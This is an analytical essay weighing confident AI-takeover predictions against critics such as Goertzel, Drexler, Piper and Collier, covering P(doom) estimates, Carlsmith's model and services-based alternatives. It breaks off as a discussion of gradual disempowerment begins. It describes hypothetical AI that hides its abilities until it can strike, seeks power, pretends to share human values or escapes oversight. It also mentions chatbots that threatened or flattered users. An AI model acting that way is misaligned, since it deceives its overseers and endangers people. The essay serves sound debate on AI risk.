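# Confident AI catastrophe scenarios and the neglect of other AI futures

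## The takeover scenario and the complaint against it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, though some large AI companies intend to, and mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked for decades what would happen to people if someone did. One well-known answer is the takeover scenario, in which misaligned superintelligent AI gains decisive power over humanity and kills or permanently disempowers it. A scenario here is a described sequence of events leading from the present to a particular future. A misaligned system has aims that differ from those its makers or users intended, but it need not be malicious or conscious. People who work on the subject use the term "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects.

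Some writers hold that an AI takeover is nearly certain unless governments stop AI development. Their critics object to this certainty and to the effect they think it has on everyone else's thinking, though several agree that a takeover could happen. The critics want more study of other development paths, meaning other ways AI and its place in society could change, whether those end well or badly.

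### The scenario in four steps

The takeover scenario begins with a rapid gain in capability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The rest of the scenario describes what happens if the machine is not docile.

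The next step in the scenario is misaligned aims, a worry older than Good's paper. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production. If a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example doesn't involve superintelligence. Later writers added that more intelligence would not correct a machine's aims, and that a superintelligence would have aims in the first place. In support of the second claim, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley-based non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the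 same as pursuing goals.

Then the system gains a decisive advantage. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes a superintelligence that hides its full abilities and intentions and makes itself either indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively or hold a position from which nobody can dislodge it. Much of the argument depends on this step, which is hard to test because a safe machine and a hostile one that is waiting to act would both behave well.

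The last step, catastrophe, requires a reason for a machine to harm people it feels nothing towards. The usual reason is called instrumental convergence. According to New Humanist, a superintelligence would seek resources and remove obstacles whatever its final goal, and humans could be both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the standard example, in which a machine given the job of making paper clips destroys humanity for raw material.

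No one person first stated the whole chain. Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might take control of mankind, and Wiener later answered people who scoffed at him. Prospect traces the industrial-age fictional version to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which artificial workers rebel and wipe out humans. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues warned that Good's intelligence explosion could lead to catastrophe and said that the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, existed to prevent it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014.

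### Possible, likely and nearly certain

The four steps on their own don't settle whether a takeover is possible (nobody can rule it out), likely (it will more probably happen than not) or nearly certain (survival would be a surprise). AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* sets out a similar chain and concludes only that the danger has "non-negligible probability". On that account, whether the argument goes through depends on quantities such as how far the machines' goals differ from ours and how large their advantage is over people who have AI tools of their own.

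Yudkowsky's estimate is among the highest. In *DoomsdAI*, the Indian paper DT Next's reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. When the reporter asked whether recent progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models had changed his mind, Yudkowsky compared this to asking a physicist whether new discoveries cast doubt on rocks falling off cliffs. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, stated without a percentage, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy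 response.

Both statements are conditional, so a person could accept them and still expect humanity to survive because governments will act in time or somebody will find a different way to build AI. Yudkowsky has not always included that condition. In 2022, according to Lawfare, he wrote that survival was "unattainable". Some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke, but Lawfare judges that his pessimism has remained stable since.

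People in the field summarize such views as a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These estimates range from near 0% to near 100%.

| Whose estimate, and when | Figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, April 2024 | below the odds of an asteroid strike | AI wiping out humanity | New Humanist |
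| AI researchers, 2023 survey | median 5%, or 10% on one wording | extinction or a similar outcome | AI Impacts' *FAQ* |
| The New York Times reporter, September 2025 | 5–10% | "AI catastrophe", by rough feel | DT Next |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | above 10% | AI wiping out humanity within a decade | Prospect |
| Yudkowsky, recalled in September 2025 | 99.5% | AI killing the reporter | DT Next |

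These estimates are hard to compare mainly because the people giving them were not all answering the same question. Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 show how much the wording matters. Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for extinction and about 20% for an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. Yudkowsky has lost patience with such estimates and told the Times reporter to "stop making up these numbers."

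Still, the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain. AI Impacts reports that the survey median, which comes from thousands of researchers, barely moved across four versions of the question. Those researchers typically treat an outcome like extinction as a real possibility but not the expected result. Near certainty and LeCun's near dismissal are both minority positions. New Humanist remarks on how certain everyone sounds while disagreeing entirely.

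### The complaint

AI researcher Ben Goertzel has objected to confident predictions of AI catastrophe since 2010. He edited an early book on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything the human brain can. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he grants that nobody can know that AGI won't cause extinction. But he objects to the step from "we can't totally rule it out" to "AGI will almost certainly kill everyone". He thinks the self-styled rationalists around Yudkowsky take that step with very little careful reasoning.

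He dates the point to an earlier essay. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, had to reconstruct the argument for near certainty himself, because he could find no clear statement of it. The full text, which IEET carries, lists four ingredients:

- A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
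- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may drift into having little respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level it will fairly probably improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

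Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and said he had seen no careful argument for the other three. He said he did not know how likely a hard takeoff was to turn out well, and he expected experiments with early systems to answer the question.

Gaps in an argument for near certainty do not show that the probability is small. In the 2025 essay, Goertzel argues for a lower probability. He says nobody will draw a mind at random, because developers will start from some version of human values and from the purpose of serving at least some humans. He adds that greater intelligence tends to bring wider compassion, and compares mammals with reptiles and earthworms. The comparison is weak support for a claim about machines, which share none of the mammals' evolutionary history.

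Goertzel also says the story of doom "distracts from real, addressable issues", by which he means AI bias, military uses and, above all, the transition between early AGI and superintelligence. If automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, and poorer countries cannot afford a basic income, he expects terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and early AGI would then develop in the worst possible conditions. He adds that by "treating beneficial AGI as impossible" the book may become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because careful people will leave the field to those who don't care about safety. A reader replied under the essay that this misstates the book, which makes its claim only about AI built with something like current technologies. The reader is right about the text, but careful people might still leave the field if they take the book's message to heart and miss that condition.

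Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, answered a question about mistakes made in building up the field of AI safety by saying that "possibilities have been mistaken for inevitabilities". He was referring to the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system must resemble an animal, a single actor with a drive to survive. Evolution gave animals that form, but Drexler sees nothing that requires software to have it, and he thinks the field has largely neglected other ways of organising intelligence that might be safer. His criticism therefore applies not only to Yudkowsky's 99.5% but also to a researcher who puts takeover at 10% and pictures only one kind of machine.

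Both critics have approaches of their own to promote. Goertzel leads work on Hyperon, an AGI system, and runs SingularityNET, a platform for decentralised AI, and his essay recommends both approaches as safer than the alternatives. He wrote his 2010 essay while developing an earlier system called OpenCog, after commenters told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. He also once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which had helped to fund OpenCog. Drexler (2018), a conference talk, calls for new models of how superintelligence will emerge, and Drexler has his own model to promote. His forecasting record is also poor. Under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, one commenter cites an evaluation of seven futurists' predictions from 1995 in which Drexler came last; he had expected complete nanotechnology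 and uploaded minds by 2026. The guide replies that Drexler describes what people could build and does not predict what they will build. That is a fair defence of a warning against inevitability, though an odd one given that he has made such predictions himself.

### Four claims inside the complaint

The complaint that the scenario narrows the debate combines at least four claims. Whether they are true does not depend on whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

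One complaint is that a vivid, detailed story of takeover leads readers to think takeover more probable than the reasons given justify. Experiments can test this by giving the story to some people and not to others, then asking both groups how probable they think takeover is.

Another complaint is that the scenario takes attention from other risks. Crowding out is the general term for attention, money or effort given to one concern reducing what another receives. The distraction hypothesis applies this to AI, claiming that talk of existential risk lowers concern about the technology's present harms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes the political version of this complaint in Prospect, warning against building regulation "around a future fantasy". Yudkowsky answers in DT Next that nobody should have asked Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear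 chain reaction, to spend his time on factory workers poisoned by radium paint. That defends a choice of priorities but leaves open whether crowding out occurs, which can only be tested with surveys, budgets and counts of news coverage. Even evidence that people still worry about biased algorithms would not fully answer Goertzel, whose main concern is a transition that mostly hasn't happened yet.

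Drexler charges that a research community has converged too early. Agreement alone cannot show this, because researchers also agree when an argument is good. The useful evidence would be a history of who worked on what, which alternatives they examined before dropping them, and how much newcomers adopted their seniors' views instead of weighing the arguments themselves.

The remaining claim is that the scenario combines with rival accounts of AI to shape what companies build. Goertzel's self-fulfilling prophecy is one form. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste reports another, from critics who think people like Soares unwittingly hype AI by making it look more powerful than it is. Evidence for the claim has to come from comparing the decisions of founders, investors and governments with some estimate of what they would have done otherwise, which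 is very hard to get.

In 2010 Goertzel was glad that only a small part of the futurist community believed the Scary Idea. Concern has grown since, though not steadily. New Humanist cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, and in which 39% of Americans worried in 2024 that AI might end the human race. After the open letters of 2023 the subject faded from conversation, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*. It came back in September 2026, when the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, set off what Prospect calls a "frenzied debate". On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a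 decade was "not unreasonable".

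## Whether the outcome can be certain when the path is not

Goertzel and Drexler both accuse people of treating one possible future as the only one. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they are confident about the ending but have never claimed to know how it will come about. If many different paths end in extinction, finding a flaw in one of them changes very little. The strength of this reply depends on how independent the paths are.

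### Easy calls and hard calls

The usual illustration is an amateur playing chess against the strongest program. The amateur can predict losing but not the program's moves, because anyone who could predict those would play as well as the program. In the terms of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Introduction*, the first online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicting the moves is a hard call and predicting the loss is an easy one.

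Why should extinction be an easy call? Kelsey Piper's 2025 review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds three explicit premises in the book:

- A superintelligent AI would be able to destroy humanity.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

For the first premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point to how easily a modern army would beat one from the 1800s, and to what humans can do to every other species. For the second, they argue that developers grow an AI system through training rather than writing it line by line, so they cannot put ethics in by hand, and the resulting aims will probably be strange. In their view, a machine with strange aims would no more happen to produce flourishing people than humans happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. It could kill everyone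 just by using up the oxygen. They also consider and reject the ideas that AI might keep people as useful workers, trading partners or pets. The third premise depends on their claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and people rarely solve a hard technical problem on the first attempt.

The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, which the AI knows people will ask it to cure. In *Resources for Part II*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each choice in the story may seem plausible but that a few such choices make any particular path very improbable. They include alternatives in the story where they can, to suggest that it ends the same way whichever path it takes. Since they do not offer the story as a forecast, a critic who shows that the virus would not work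 has not refuted anything they assert. Readers may well still find the detailed story more convincing than the bare claim (psychologists call one form of this error the conjunction fallacy).

The chess comparison is weaker than it seems, because chess players start with equal pieces and can both see the whole board. A strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a decent amateur, and humanity would start with all the factories and power stations. One objection in the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* is that people act in the world under great uncertainty, so greater intelligence may help only on average over a very long time and may not decide a single contest. Even a much cleverer person can't forecast next year's weather. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a large enough advantage overcomes bad luck, and Piper agrees. She likens human plans for containing a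 superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans for stealing cookies.

But a chess program is built to win. The comparison addresses what would happen if a superintelligence opposed humanity, not whether it would.

### Required steps and alternative routes

An argument is conjunctive when its conclusion requires several premises to all be true. Suppose there are six, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the conclusion is probably false even though each premise is likely.

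An argument is disjunctive when any one of several routes is enough to produce the outcome. If six independent routes each have a 20% chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that at least one will, so someone who finds every route unlikely should still expect the outcome.

Soares says that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that it can happen in many ways, whereas survival requires several things to go right together. People had told him that he seemed to think humanity would have to walk a tightrope to reach catastrophe, and he replied that it would have to walk one to survive. He thinks a leading AI organisation must know a way of using its AI that stops everyone else from destroying the world, and must have enough time to make the system safe. Its researchers must foresee each lethal problem, its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and nobody may leak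 the technology. On that basis he put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the same future differently. The three philosophers describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
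- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these four stories is enough to prevent doom, so doom requires all four to fail. The estimate of P(doom) is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on down the list. Doom here means extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy within the next few thousand years. This table gives the chance that each story succeeds if the stories above it have failed.

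| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6%** | **22%** | **48%** | **66%** |

Small disagreements about each story multiply into a very large one about P(doom). The pessimist gives each story a ninth of the chance that the strong optimist gives it and ends up with a P(doom) 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable, and they mainly want to show how hard it is to keep P(doom) low. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep P(doom) at or below 5%.

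The book's title assumes that somebody has built superintelligence, so both plateau stories have already failed and only the alignment and oversight stories remain. With the pessimist's figures, P(doom) is then 81%. To reach near certainty, such as 95%, a person would have to give each remaining story a chance of about 2.5%.

Soares could accept this arithmetic and still deny that 2.5% is extreme, because each survival story has its own requirements, such as oversight working every time. Cappelen and colleagues argue similarly that most safety methods depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. If oversight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Survival therefore looks easier to someone listing the ways to achieve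 it than to someone listing what each way requires. Both lists can be accurate, but neither is enough to determine how likely survival is.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the takeover scenario came from Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he circulated in 2021, he considered systems that are highly capable, make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they would gain from power over humans. His six premises all concern the period before 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later set them beside its own version of the argument. In brief, Carlsmith supposed that

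1. people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost;
2. they will have strong incentives to do so;
3. systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy;
4. some deployed systems will seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars;
5. this will grow until it permanently disempowers all of humanity;
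6. and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. When he used low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A version with three premises also gave about 5%. He later raised his figure to above 10%, and the original estimate is now mostly of historical interest, but people still argue about the method.

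Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well-reasoned but its 5% estimate much too low. He wrote that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near a half. With n steps, the final estimate then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these. Yudkowsky had named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided the contest for the Republican nomination into stages and reached a low estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning it. A candidate who gets through the first two stages probably has some strength that will help with the rest, so the later probabilities should rise steeply.

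Yudkowsky has used the label less carefully. In a comment under *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he mocked "Carlsmith's Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate of 5%" for allowing only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other commenters pointed out that the 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, and he accepted the correction.

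The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is sound. People misapply it when they treat an optional step as necessary, or forget to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Carlsmith made a similar argument in reply to Soares. He said some claims are conjunctive, such as a forecast that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The skill is in dividing an argument at its natural steps and making whatever links them a separate premise. For AI risk, he suggested links such as a fast take-off, general human incompetence and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

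Soares also put his own numbers into Carlsmith's two formats and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that he too had fallen for the fallacy a little. The gap's small size also suggests that the format explains only a small part of the difference between 5% and 77%, at least for someone on guard against the error. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about AI. Carlsmith thought so too. He put more weight than Soares on hopeful answers to many questions, from how hard alignment is to how fast AI will improve, and the differences added up.

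The same mistake can push an estimate upwards. Soares noted that in a disjunctive argument, reasonable-sounding uncertainty about six routes drives the answer towards 63 in 64. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* adds that hardly anybody does this sum explicitly. People just call a case disjunctive, and the listener supplies a high number. Anyone who calls the case for AI ruin disjunctive still has to show that the routes are separate.

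### What the routes have in common

Suppose there are ten routes to catastrophe, each with a 30% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 97%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each route has a 60% chance if the assumption is true. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of catastrophe falls to just under 50%. Adding a hundred more routes of the same kind could not raise it above 50%. Soares accepts an equivalent limit on his own argument, that no list of obstacles can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

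Defenders of the takeover scenario can point to several ways that two of its steps could happen. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls the claim that AI can quickly outperform humans disjunctive, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. For the method of attack, Soares mentions unlimited hacking, engineered organisms, molecular machines, direct manipulation of human minds and undiscovered physics. This list is less varied than it looks, because, as Carlsmith told Soares, the stories become harder to tell without the exotic technologies and the unlimited hacking.

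Both steps concern what a superintelligence could do, which Piper already grants. She has argued with Yudkowsky for years about the rest, and she finds two further premises that run through the book with hardly any defence. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review, Collier makes a similar complaint about the book's account of how superintelligence will arrive. Even so, Collier counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligence, and Piper thinks it outrageous that companies are trying to build it.

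#### A sudden jump

Collier mainly objects to the idea of a fast take-off, the "hard takeoff" for which Goertzel had seen no careful argument. She finds two sentences on it in the book's introduction and no defence of it anywhere. Yet she thinks the claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on it, because if AI improves gradually, people can learn from each step. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her essay, said his arguments do not need a fast take-off, but Collier disagrees.

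Yudkowsky is partly right. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system able to defeat humanity, and the good behaviour of systems that had no chance of winning is poor evidence of how that one would behave. But without the jump, his argument needs the premise that studying weaker systems will teach researchers too little about stronger ones, however many years they have. Collier identifies this premise too, and says most people in AI safety do their research because they reject it. Carlsmith also doubts that "operating in the real world" is a single irreversible step. He expects developers to deploy systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and take back control.

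Soares answers that useful warnings may never come. He thinks few systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage yet too weak to kill everyone, so AI could pass through that range very quickly. This reintroduces something close to a jump. He adds that people would waste a warning anyway, as he thinks they did with the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars but did not stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but notes that the world reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

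Scott Alexander, a blogger who recommends the book though he is much less certain than its authors, makes an argument that doesn't need a jump. In a 2026 open letter, he responds to the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superintelligence. Alexander says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. His argument "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just short of human ability. He also reminds Pinker of their exchange in 2022, when GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two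 already there, a problem that GPT-4 could solve.

This is a good answer to Pinker, and it removes the jump from the first step of the scenario. But an argument about rising ability can only show that AI will become superintelligent. Concluding that everyone will then die requires further premises about its aims.

#### A single agent

Collier also says the book assumes that the danger will come from one superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. Even the proponents of *AI 2027*, a forecast she calls relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs to grow more capable over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. Drexler's alternative, a collection of specialised AI services, has no single agent.

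This is the easiest of the shared assumptions to drop. The case that Grace (2022) sets out and then criticises in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* allows two endings: superhuman AI destroys humanity rapidly, or many such systems gradually gain power and resources until they control the future. Cappelen and colleagues describe a danger without superintelligence, in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run much of the economy and the weapons and come into conflict with people. They also consider whether misaligned AIs might hold one another in check, but doubt this would last, because the balance between danger and safety would keep shifting and one bad period could be enough for catastrophe.

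Catastrophe does not require a single AI system acting alone. But with many systems, the outcome depends on whether they cooperate, whether some of them side with humans, and how long any balance holds. The analogy to chess does not make that outcome easy to predict.

#### Aims that training cannot shape

Every route in the takeover scenario requires AI whose aims conflict with human survival, whether the AI is fast or slow and whether there is one system or a million. The critics' case is strongest on this point. Piper observes that an AI will answer "four" every time she asks it for two plus two, so training makes some behaviour reliable. She also notes that chatbots have threatened people and discouraged suicidal users from seeking help. After reading the book, she still didn't know whether developers could shape an AI's aims well enough.

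Grace argues that an AI's values need not match anyone's exactly, since people differ in their values without most of them being a catastrophe for the others. Nobody has measured how close the match needs to be, or how close training gets. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one part, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would ruin a face too, but systems that learn from many pictures of faces almost never leave it out. Her comparison works only if the system really takes on the values it displays. She concedes that a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share human values could have almost any values.

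Soares thinks that building a system that defers to humans "all the way down" would require a mastery of AI's inner workings that nobody is close to having. Collier is unconvinced by the book's argument for a similar conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that AI will have alien aims because developers grow it, yet Yudkowsky already expected alien aims in 2006, when he thought people would design AI by hand. And growing AI from human writing might well give it familiar motives. She gives the example of flattering chatbots, which do harm for the ordinary reason that flattery keeps customers. She agrees that methods that control today's chatbots may fail on far more capable systems.

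Before asking which aims AI will have, we can ask whether it will have dangerous ones at all. Grace distinguishes a system that consistently pursues one outcome by every available means from one that merely tends to bring it about. The second kind might make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would, and never think of manipulating everybody's brains. Buyers might prefer the second kind, since employers often like staff who follow rules. Soares doubts that anyone can separate the ability from the aims so neatly. Designing a molecular machine that works means concentrating on the few facts that matter out of a vast number, and he already calls that planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith answers that such planning may stay within its task. His example is squirrels, which evolved to store nuts for the winter but do nothing else that a clever planner in their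 position would do.

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems, including a theorem that Soares co-wrote in 2015. If the challenges succeed, power-seeking may still be likely, but anyone arguing that it is will need evidence about the systems that training actually produces.

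### What near certainty would require

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need to know the path. They do need four things to be true on almost every path:

- AI able enough to count as superintelligent will pursue long-term goals, even if its makers want a tool that answers questions.
- Training will leave those goals too far from human ones for people to survive, and incentives or bargaining will not make up the difference.
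- Weaker systems will not teach people enough to correct this in time, or people will ignore what they learn.
- Once the goals conflict, neither humans nor other AI systems will be able to stop the result.

For a 95% chance of extinction, each of these would need a probability of almost 99%, given the ones before it. For Yudkowsky's 99.5%, each would need nearly 99.9%. Soares would object that this is another multiplication in stages, and he would be right that the later probabilities should rise once the earlier ones are granted. But his own quick figures for Carlsmith's three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%. Leaving out the first, which concerns whether people can build such systems by 2070, the other two multiply to about 90%, a very high estimate of the danger that still leaves a one in ten chance of avoiding it. He thought these figures somewhat low.

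The higher figures would be much easier to justify if researchers showed, across different kinds of system and at rising levels of ability, that they can shape a system's aims only on the surface. A theorem that applied to trained systems and not just to idealised agents would also help a good deal. Nobody has produced either. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about present AI when those facts help them and rely on pure reason when they don't. That is a little unfair to Soares, who has named things that would make him more hopeful: a great improvement in human competence, superintelligence arriving after 2070, or a system that could design molecular machines by something like blind instinct. But only the third bears directly on what superintelligence would be like, since the first two concern how people would respond and how long they would have.

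Another way to get near certainty is to define superintelligence so that catastrophe follows. Piper accepts that "game over" would follow from an AI that can do anything any human has done, carries out long-term plans and has no particular wish for people to live happily. That definition already assumes most of the disputed premises. She accepts the book's title on those terms but bets that nobody will succeed in building such an AI. She guesses that the leading companies will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects and far from it in others. The title could then be true but no guide to what to expect from the AI that companies actually build.

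## Other paths AI could take, and how much they are studied

The uneven AI that Piper expects resembles a future Drexler had already described in detail. Writers have contrasted at least six development paths, including Drexler's, with the takeover scenario. Three of the six are also catastrophes, so the dispute over neglect is only partly between pessimists and optimists.

### AI as a collection of services

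In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing superintelligence as a single agent, an idea he traces to an idealised model of human decision-makers. He starts instead from the work of AI developers, who carry out research and produce systems that perform tasks for people. His alternative, "comprehensive AI services", is a large collection of systems that can together do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any such agent running them.

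The path begins with AI services that each do a bounded job, such as translation, with bounded resources. AI research consists of jobs too, so some services help developers build better services. The collection grows until it covers nearly every task, including developing new services as needed. If someone later builds a superintelligent agent with open-ended goals, people will already have superintelligent services to help them detect and contain it.

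Drexler thinks automated research is the most direct route to Good's intelligence explosion, but he expects the improvement to come from many separate tools under human guidance rather than from one machine.

*Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (Alexander, 2019) explains why people might build AI as separate systems for different tasks. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately. They could likewise build one AI system to translate and another to plan election campaigns. A superintelligent translation program would handle multilingual puns better than any human and still have no wish to take over the world, or even to get better at translating.

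Drexler grants that his model "brings ample risks". Services could empower bad actors, expose people to seductive and addictive applications, and help someone build the dangerous kind of agent. He also says researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo makes the fullest case against the model. Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed it with Drexler several times, broadly agrees that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he doubts that the services will stay separate. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

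Ngo used his own essay as one example. Writing it required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and he could not see how anyone would divide that work among several services. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so a developer whose services all need similar faculties would save effort by merging them. Firms will also want fewer humans involved. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on how another AI carries it out, the firm has no reason to keep the chief executive, and what remains may be a single system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

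Soares's reply to Drexler, published in July 2022, is shorter and harsher. He addresses an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. He thinks developers who split AI into services will either miss what makes intelligence powerful, so that the services don't matter, or end up with so much general intelligence in one service that the whole alignment problem comes back. He also expects other people's undivided systems to improve rapidly and end the world before anyone can use the services to prevent it.

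Soares's reply depends on what he calls the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. This closely resembles the fast take-off that Collier found undefended. If ability grows more evenly, services could become very useful long before any of them is generally intelligent enough to be dangerous. Ngo's objection is harder to answer because it requires only ordinary commercial pressure, not a sudden turn. Another weakness of the plan for containing rogue agents is that it assumes a period in which defenders have superintelligent services and nobody has yet used the same services to design an agent. Drexler argues that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile and easily disrupted, which would help the defenders but doesn't guarantee them that period.

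Events since 2019 have gone against part of Drexler's model. Alexander could write then that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs and that nobody had a reason to write one that both translated and played Go. Today's leading chatbots are general systems that the same person may use for programming, medical questions and love letters. Drexler partly allowed for this, arguing that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do a bounded job. A chatbot that answers a question and stops fits his model, but the agents that companies now sell to carry out long projects with little supervision fit Ngo's forecast better.

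### Losing influence without a takeover

Ngo's redundant chief executive is a small example of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen throughout society.

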